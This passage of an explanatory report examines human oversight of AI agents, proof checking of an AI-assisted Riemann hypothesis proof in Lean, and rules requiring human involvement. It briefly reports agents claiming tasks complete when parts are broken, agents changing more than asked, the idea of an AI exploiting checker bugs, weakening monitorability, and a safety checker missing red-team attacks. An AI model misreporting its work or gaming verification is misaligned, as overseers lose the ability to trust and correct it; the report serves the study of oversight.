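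It therefore makes more sense to reserve human approval for irreversible actions than for a fixed share of all actions. Few actions seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The actions came from agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At that rate, a person would see 8 requests per 1,000 actions and could give each one a minute. The share is only a rough guide, because an AI model did this classification too, without knowing much about the systems around each action. Reserving approval for irreversible actions also relies on software to recognise them.

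That reliance is the best argument against calling the arrangement human control. Like the fence around an industrial robot, the checker keeps working when nobody is paying attention. But engineers know what a fence will stop, whereas the checker's judgment comes from training, and users get no notice of the dangerous actions it lets through. Somebody therefore has to keep testing it. A single developer would see too few failures to learn anything, but the seller and outsiders can do the testing. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British safety company, test the checker with artificial attacks, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Much of the oversight of single steps has in effect moved from thousands of users to a few people who evaluate the checker. On the evidence so far, these evaluators do it better, but users have to trust what they report.

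### Stepping in and being asked

Experienced users had begun to work this way before the checker existed. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. At four turns per session, 9% means roughly one interruption every three sessions.

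The company reads this as active supervision, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rising interruption rate has other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. New users can also reject a command at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, while users who have switched off the prompts can only interrupt.

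Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and 51% because it changed more than they had asked for, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to be good at noticing when the work is going in the wrong direction, but they may rarely notice a harmful step on the way to a result they want.

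The agent can also stop on its own to ask for input. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In 13% of cases it asked the user to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Stopping to ask is close to the rule roboticists recommend for handing over control. The user doesn't have to keep watching and gets the question with its context.

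In the same survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when their instructions were ambiguous. But an agent asks only if something in its processing marks the situation as uncertain. If it misreads an instruction and the misreading leaves no apparent doubt, it carries on without asking. Anthropic, which trains its models to ask, concedes that they may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

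Anthropic argues from these findings that governments should not require a person to approve every action of an agent. Such a rule, it says, would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer, and regulators should look instead at whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company would benefit commercially from the absence of such a rule, but its argument is still good, because the testers who approved every action made almost no difference to safety. Being in a position to intervene is hard, however, when an agent works for a long time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which anybody can watch. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a scrolling record for that long, especially if they supervise several agents at once, as Waymo's assistants do with cars. They check the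 work afterwards instead, using whatever account of it the interface gives them.

### Reading the record afterwards

Most agents leave a record of their plans, actions and reasons, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in such records. Its three studies used a web-browsing agent rather than a coding agent, and each involved twelve employees of a large technology company.

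In the first study, people gave the agent three everyday tasks, could edit its plan and take over its browser, and had to approve irreversible steps. The agent went wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping basket, five of ten to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and ten of twelve to compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant believed the agent's record that it had added three items to the basket, though only two were there.

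Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many checked only the final answer. That is reasonable for a pizza order but fails for the aquarium, because a total based on an invented price looks just as good as one based on a real price.

The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough, and the reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can easily show that the agent visited the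 right website, but it is hard to tell from one that the agent misread the page.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, little better than guessing. With the new display, they took less time to catch an error, about 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence in those answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

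One cause may be that the checklist relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark next to it. As with the traffic lights that rated ChatGPT's diagnoses, a reassuring sign does harm when it is wrong. A better display would mark a requirement as met only after something other than the agent had confirmed it. Participants did value the list of assumptions, the part of the display most likely to tell them something they didn't know. An estimated price for a child, for example, would belong at the top of that list.

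These were small studies, and the third gave people only about five minutes for each answer. Interviews with working developers suggest that professionals have similar trouble. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits and standing instructions before a task, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed the code at the end, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. Many split their work into small pieces, so there was little to watch and each piece was easier to check.

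Reviewing the code was the hardest part. Developers found the agent's code slower to read than their own, and if they asked the agent to fix one problem, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer reported reading and approving every line, because colleagues in meetings relied on a developer knowing how the code worked. Most took shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four of them.

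Some developers read the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. A plan is useful beforehand but is a weak record of what happened, since half of the developers in the later survey had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for. Others assumed the code was correct if it passed its tests. This is a much better shortcut, because a test runs the code itself and doesn't rely on the agent's description. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and if the agent also wrote them, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Many developers skimmed file names, summaries and function headings for anything odd.

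The riskiest habit was trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they all "looked legit". Another ran the same request on two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can easily share a mistake. People who need the agent most, because they lack the knowledge to do the work, are also the least able to check it. Likewise, in the diagnosis experiments, people who were better at a task than the AI were also better at deciding when to believe it.

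Coding sessions succeed more often when users understand the task. Anthropic had a model rate users' understanding of their task, whatever their profession. Sessions with novices ended in success, confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else. Users with a moderate understanding did nearly as well as experts, which is encouraging because an organisation can realistically bring most of its staff to that level.

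The interviews date from the summer of 2025. Agents have since taken on much longer tasks, which makes it harder to review everything at the end. Monitoring agents' actions or written reasoning while they work may not make up for this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the UK AI Security Institute, says that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

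### How supervision wears people down

Supervising an agent is tiring even when the agent saves work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. About 41% often had agents report a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken.

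Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is a fault of current designs, which wear out the abilities supervisors need, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing side effects. The record they work from is long, grows faster than they can read it, and follows the structure of the agent's processing instead of the questions a supervisor would ask. Under that load, people fall back on quick judgments such as whether a text sounds competent. Over months, they also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

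Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge didn't have to consider. AI developers often train models on people's reactions, and may count an approval as a sign of good work. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. A model trained on such approvals would then produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, making careful review even less likely, without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether this happens, but the agreement-seeking behaviour that AI models learn from human ratings shows that the first steps are realistic.

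The argument is stronger on fatigue, which fits well with the fall from 17% to 5% during a single session. The long-term evidence for lost ability is thinner. It includes a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from supervising an agent. The Polish colonoscopy figures also showed how hard it is to separate lost skill from other changes.

Some of their remedies are for the developers of agents, and others are for the organisations that use them. An interface can make people think before they approve, for instance by having them record their own view first or asking what assumption their approval rests on. It can also batch related actions, so that the user reviews a complete piece of work instead of twenty fragments. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between supervised and unaided work, and divide long tasks into shifts. They can also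 choose supervisors who know the subject, make sure the person who approves the work doesn't profit from approving it, and drop productivity targets that penalise people for taking time to review.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures together, and the evidence for each is uneven. Recording one's own view first did not protect people from wrong advice about heart sounds. Breaks address the decline over a session, but even fresh testers let through five in six dangerous commands. Batches look more promising because they resemble the plans that users do read. Also, among the developers surveyed, those who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive kinds of action without scrutiny. This is only a correlation, though, and careful people may do both.

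The most informative proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches. Bainbridge objected that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system. This is less of a problem with agents, because many users already trust them too much and the employer can explain afterwards which errors were planted. Suppose a developer meets one planted error every working day, or about 20 a month. Someone who catches 14% would find about 3, and someone who catches 90% would find about 18, so a month is enough to tell them apart, but not to distinguish 80% from 90%. Employers could also use the same records to spy on staff or rank them, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people who fear for their jobs may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

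Mitchell and colleagues doubt that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents change faster than people can get used to them. The studies of web agents also give reason to doubt that better explanations and records will be enough, since the best display made people quicker and more confident without helping them find more errors. The agents in use now still need supervision, even if oversight becomes unnecessary once developers can train AI to do reliably what people want, because nobody can yet show that they have done this.

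If individual users can do so little, others must share the duty. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied how people work with agents in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Users can't create most of these conditions alone, because the companies that build and deploy agents decide what the screen shows, how long an action waits before it runs, and whether anyone can reverse it.

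Those companies can also relieve people of some of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues list automated checks of anything that doesn't require judgment as one remedy. A computer can confirm that a program still passes its tests, or that only the two files concerned with dates have changed, as reliably the thousandth time as the first. The developer then only has to judge whether the tests describe what the invoice page is supposed to do, which no test can settle.

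## Mathematics: checking proofs that AI has written

Mathematicians can often write down exactly what they want to prove, whereas a developer can't exactly define a good invoice page. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. (The trivial zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on.) Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below any given point can differ from the expected number.

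On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain it. Nobody, including Alpöge, had read all of it, yet within a day other mathematicians had good reason to accept it.

### Who did what

Alpöge chose both the approach and the problem, which he had planned to work on since his student days. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes combining two ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and finding the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

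He gives one example. The proof is based on an older argument about a related problem, but that argument uses a property that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude and Alpöge imitated it with a chain of many copies of a construction called a theta lift. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum of length X, or 1,000 links for a sum of length one million. Alpöge knew little about some of the mathematics this required, and his account of the parts where Claude was the expert partly paraphrases Claude's own summary.

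The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. This account comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude, so outsiders can't easily judge how much his guidance mattered.

Earlier, when somebody asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis, it failed but proved something related, and recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague then examined the work to understand it. That kind of examination was no longer practical for the new proof in November. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge looked at one and found that its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

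### How Lean checks a proof

The code is in Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant for precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of computer-checked mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. Lean's users consider a proof valid only after a small program called the kernel has checked it (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). The kernel applies fixed rules of logic, which don't depend on why a step is useful or where the argument is going.

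A two-line example, adapted from one on Lean's website, shows what this does and doesn't achieve.

Definition: n is prime if 1 < n and no k with 1 < k < n divides n.

Theorem: every n greater than 1 has a prime factor.

The proof of the theorem starts with any n greater than 1. If n is prime, it is its own prime factor. Otherwise some smaller k, also greater than 1, divides it. By the same argument, k has a prime factor, which also divides n. For n = 12, k could be 6, and its prime factor 3 also divides 12. The kernel checks that each step follows from the definition or from earlier steps. If the proof left out the case where n is prime, the kernel would reject it.

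Suppose someone leaves "1 < n and" out of the definition. No whole number lies between 1 and 1, so 1 counts as prime. Since 1 divides everything, the theorem has a one-line proof that gives 1 as the prime factor. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the conclusion follows from the definition. The theorem still reads "every n greater than 1 has a prime factor", but it is now worthless. Only a person who reads the definition and knows what "prime" should mean will notice.

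A mis-stated theorem cannot pass the check if the mistake makes it false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and Lean will not accept any proof of it. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove without making it false.

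People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but they can leave the proof to the kernel. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had done most of this reading in advance, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement that they had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that statement. As long as somebody checked that the proof was of this same statement, neither Alpöge nor Claude could change the statement to suit the proof.

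### A day of checking

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which rules out the trick with the missing clause. Lean's kernel and several other checkers had accepted every step.

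*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted them. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. A second, independently written kernel then checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

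When Sutherland (2026) ran that second kernel for *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 17 million lines would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. The kernel also checks every line equally strictly, while people who approve an agent's commands become less careful within a single session.

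The weak point is the kernel, which is software and can contain bugs. Breitner writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an AI try this unless asked. Lean's developers now encourage people to write many different checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

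Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped check a proof that Anthropic's AI had written. Claude only operated the checkers, though. It would have been troubling if they had asked for its opinion instead. Rubinstein also published his scripts, and other people obtained the same results. The Lean community ran its checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the code contained something malicious.

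On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The theorems were word for word the same, so nobody had to work out what had changed in the proof. Rubinstein ran the checks again, and by the next day the short version had passed them all, with six different kernels.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

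A larger release six weeks earlier shows how important the formal version is. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 6 October, with progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than a day. The model had produced most of the results from a single prompt, without the weeks of expert guidance that Alpöge gave Claude.

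About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of the three had code. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof that depended on it. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, because nobody could have read the rest in a day.

The Lean code that comes with a manuscript doesn't always prove its main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard had no reason to think the theorems would fail further tests. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper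 "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

There is a subtler trap when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The faulty proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are never negative. But at x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The code proves the theorem, but the written argument is still wrong, and the successful check might persuade someone that the argument is right.

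Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In places, the Lean code proves a weaker intermediate result than the paper states, or reaches its result by a different argument. They conclude that the code doesn't show that the paper is correct, though they don't say the paper is wrong, and they want written proofs to still go through peer review. People learn from the paper, not the code, so to stay in control they need to know that the paper matches what the computer checked, just as they need to know that an agent's summary matches its work.

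When a proof isn't written in code that Lean can check, mathematicians have to rely on readers, though AI can speed up the reading. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Such a search can expose a bad proof, but finding no problems is much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than passing a Lean check.

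### When "correct" is hard to state

In the diagnosis experiments, people who were worse than the AI at a task were also worse at deciding when to believe it. Alpöge avoided this problem because checking the proof required much less ability than finding it, so he could know the result was right without mastering all of Claude's mathematics. This is the best evidence so far that people can safely use work that is beyond them. There was also time to check the proof, and a false one would have done little harm in the meantime.

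But the method works only when people can say exactly what would count as correct, which can be difficult even in mathematics. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the most complicated groups were right. A draft statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, depends on more than 10,000 lines. When statements are this long, people again have to review AI-written code that they may not have the patience to read.

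Outside mathematics, there may be no exact statement to prove. Engineers could prove that a program never deletes a file outside a given folder, because "outside the folder" has an exact meaning. Nobody can write an equally exact definition of an appointment that suits the patient, or of a well-judged cut during an operation. A proof about a simplified definition would have the same flaw as the theorem about primes with the missing clause.

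### Knowing that it is true

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, which a check by Lean's kernel can't show. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to that proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November, the draft had 265 pages and still rested on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove outright.

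Shortening the code is of limited help. At ten seconds a line, a person could read all 76,000 lines in about five weeks, but could follow every step and still miss the idea that connects them. Alpöge calls the proof only a step, and intends to understand it properly and explain it to others.

In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could keep a problem from leading to further advances. His example was the Navier–Stokes problem, whose answer would make little difference to weather forecasting. Much of its value lay in the methods mathematicians would develop while solving it. If the AI develops those methods and people only verify the answer, they won't know what else the methods can do unless they ask the AI.

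## Rules that require a human: the EU AI Act, weapons policy and a prescribing pilot in Utah

Lawmakers often require a person to take part in a decision because they can't define exactly what makes a hiring decision fair or an air strike justified. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a correct proof, so they can accept one they have not read. How much protection requiring a person gives depends on who the person is, what they must be able to do, when they act, and who checks that the arrangement works. These details differ greatly among the EU's AI Act, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, and Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments.

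| | EU AI Act | US Directive 3000.09 | Utah's agreement with Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the human? | Staff chosen by the organisation that uses the AI | Commanders and operators | Licensed physicians |
| What must they be able to do? | Understand, override and stop the system | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Approve or reject prescriptions, and later review them |
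| When do they act? | While the system is in use | Often before the weapon has found a target | Before the prescription for the first 100 patients, afterwards for the rest |
| Who checks? | Mostly the company that made the AI, with national authorities able to investigate | Senior defence officials | The state, with outside auditors |

### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list, and cars fall under separate vehicle rules.

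Article 14 puts the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build safeguards into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The article's fourth paragraph lists five things that the overseer, such as a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants, must be able to do.

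(a) *Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults.* The recruiter should know, for instance, that the provider tested the software only on applicants for office jobs. Faults are harder to notice. If the software begins to rank older applicants too low, someone who fills six posts a year won't see enough cases to detect the pattern.

(b) *Remain aware of automation bias.* The Act is one of the few laws that mention a psychological effect by name. Awareness is a weak defence, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored much lower when ChatGPT's advice was flawed.

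(c) *Interpret the output correctly.* The recruiter has to know whether a score of 80 means that the applicant ranks above 80% of the others or that the software estimates an 80% chance of a successful hire.

(d) *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* The recruiter can interview the applicant ranked fortieth, but might not if their manager demands a written reason for every departure from the ranking and none for following it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that present systems penalise the person who has this power.

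(e) *Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.* This is trivial for ranking software but much harder for a machine in motion, as Waymo's waiting cars showed during the San Francisco power cut.

These clauses cover seeing, intervening and undoing, which are three of the four powers of control. The fourth, setting the goal, belongs mostly to the provider and the deployer. The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't specify how much time the recruiter gets per applicant or how many errors they should catch. A recruiter could have all five abilities and still accept every ranking. A lenient regulator could be satisfied with a manual, a training course and a stop button, while a strict one could point out that the first paragraph requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and ask the provider for evidence that they do.

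Only the fifth paragraph requires a person to approve each decision, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

If each of the two people wrongly accepts 30% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 9%. However, software that searches a million faces returns those most similar to the face in the picture, so its false matches are look-alikes that tend to fool both people, and the true figure could be close to 30%. National or EU law can also waive the requirement for a second person in police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, though these are some of the uses in which a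 false match does the most harm.

### What deployers must do, and from when

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them.

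McClune complains that nobody says how to provide a competent overseer or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint about enforcement is too harsh, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties. The complaint about competence is fair for now. The EU's standards committee is supposed to provide the missing guidance, and a company that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply, but the European standard on oversight was still a draft in July 2026.

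The missing standards are also one reason these duties don't yet apply. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as the recruiter's. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products, which would include most medical software. The new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include Articles 14 and 26.

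For now, providers and deployers have only a general duty to support their staff's "AI literacy". The 2024 text required them to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Postponing the duties is defensible, because a company that had to prove compliance without any standard would probably produce only paperwork. But the Act as passed in 2024 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. If the EU applies that exemption from the new dates, each month of delay will allow more systems onto the market without tested oversight.

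### Judgment over the use of force

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

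This doesn't mean that a person must approve each strike, although people often read it that way. The US government has explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why a weapon is used, so manual control of the weapon isn't necessary.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the air-defence radars in a valley. Under the directive, and subject to the law of war, the commander could let drones search the valley for an hour and attack anything that emits a certain military radar signal. A person would have judged this use of force, but before anyone knew where the radars were. If an ambulance stopped beside one of them forty minutes later, the drone would attack unless its own software detected the ambulance or a supervisor happened to be watching. If the rule instead required approval of each strike, the drone would send an operator a picture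 of the radar and wait for a command, and the operator might see the ambulance.

The best reason for the looser wording is speed. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If six come at once, an operator has about eight seconds for each, before subtracting the time an interceptor needs to reach it. An enemy can also jam the radio link, cutting a drone off from the operator who would approve its strikes. And requiring approval for every strike doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgment, because people who approve one request after another stop reading them.

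But a weapon that waits for approval at least does nothing when the operator is absent or undecided, and broad permission given in advance removes this protection. The word "appropriate" also sets no minimum, so it is hard to say what would violate the requirement.

The directive's firmer requirements concern the weapon and the people who approve it. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. If it can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the armed forces use it, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can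 waive this review for an urgent military need.

"Semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that this category includes weapons that identify and attack targets on their own. For example, an operator might select "the tanks in that column", and the missile would then identify which vehicles are tanks.

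In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the 2023 version as US policy. Congress requires the department to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of waivers. But the department still judges for itself whether the level of human judgment is appropriate.

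### What Washington and Beijing left unwritten

No equivalent rule binds both the United States and China. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

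The public accounts don't specify which decisions count, what "involved" means, or how either side would check. On a loose reading, "involved" includes a commander who switches on a swarm of drones and leaves. In November 2024, both governments published a statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower, but it makes clear which decision it covers.

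Compliance would be difficult to check even with a signed agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval or attacks by itself, and its owner can change that setting in a minute. A written agreement would still help, because officers on both sides could build its terms into training and procedures, and each government could hold the other to a definite promise.

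### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a state rule temporarily for one company, to learn whether the rule needs changing. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot under such an agreement on 5 October 2026. An adult answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

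The AI can choose only from approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists "hard stops" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, including severe acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding, that make the software refuse a patient or refer them to a person. The office is less willing to allow a test if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so acne is a sensible place to start, because a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream.

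Human involvement decreases in three stages, according to the company's description quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the first stage, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample every month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person. The state's description largely matches the company's, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

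On either account, the physician is in the loop only for the first 100 patients. After that, a patient may already be using the cream when a physician first looks at the case, so the review is an audit that can't prevent the first mistake.

### What a hundred cases can show

Suppose the physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients. If each prescription has a chance p of a serious error, and the cases are unrelated, the chance of seeing none in 100 is

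(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

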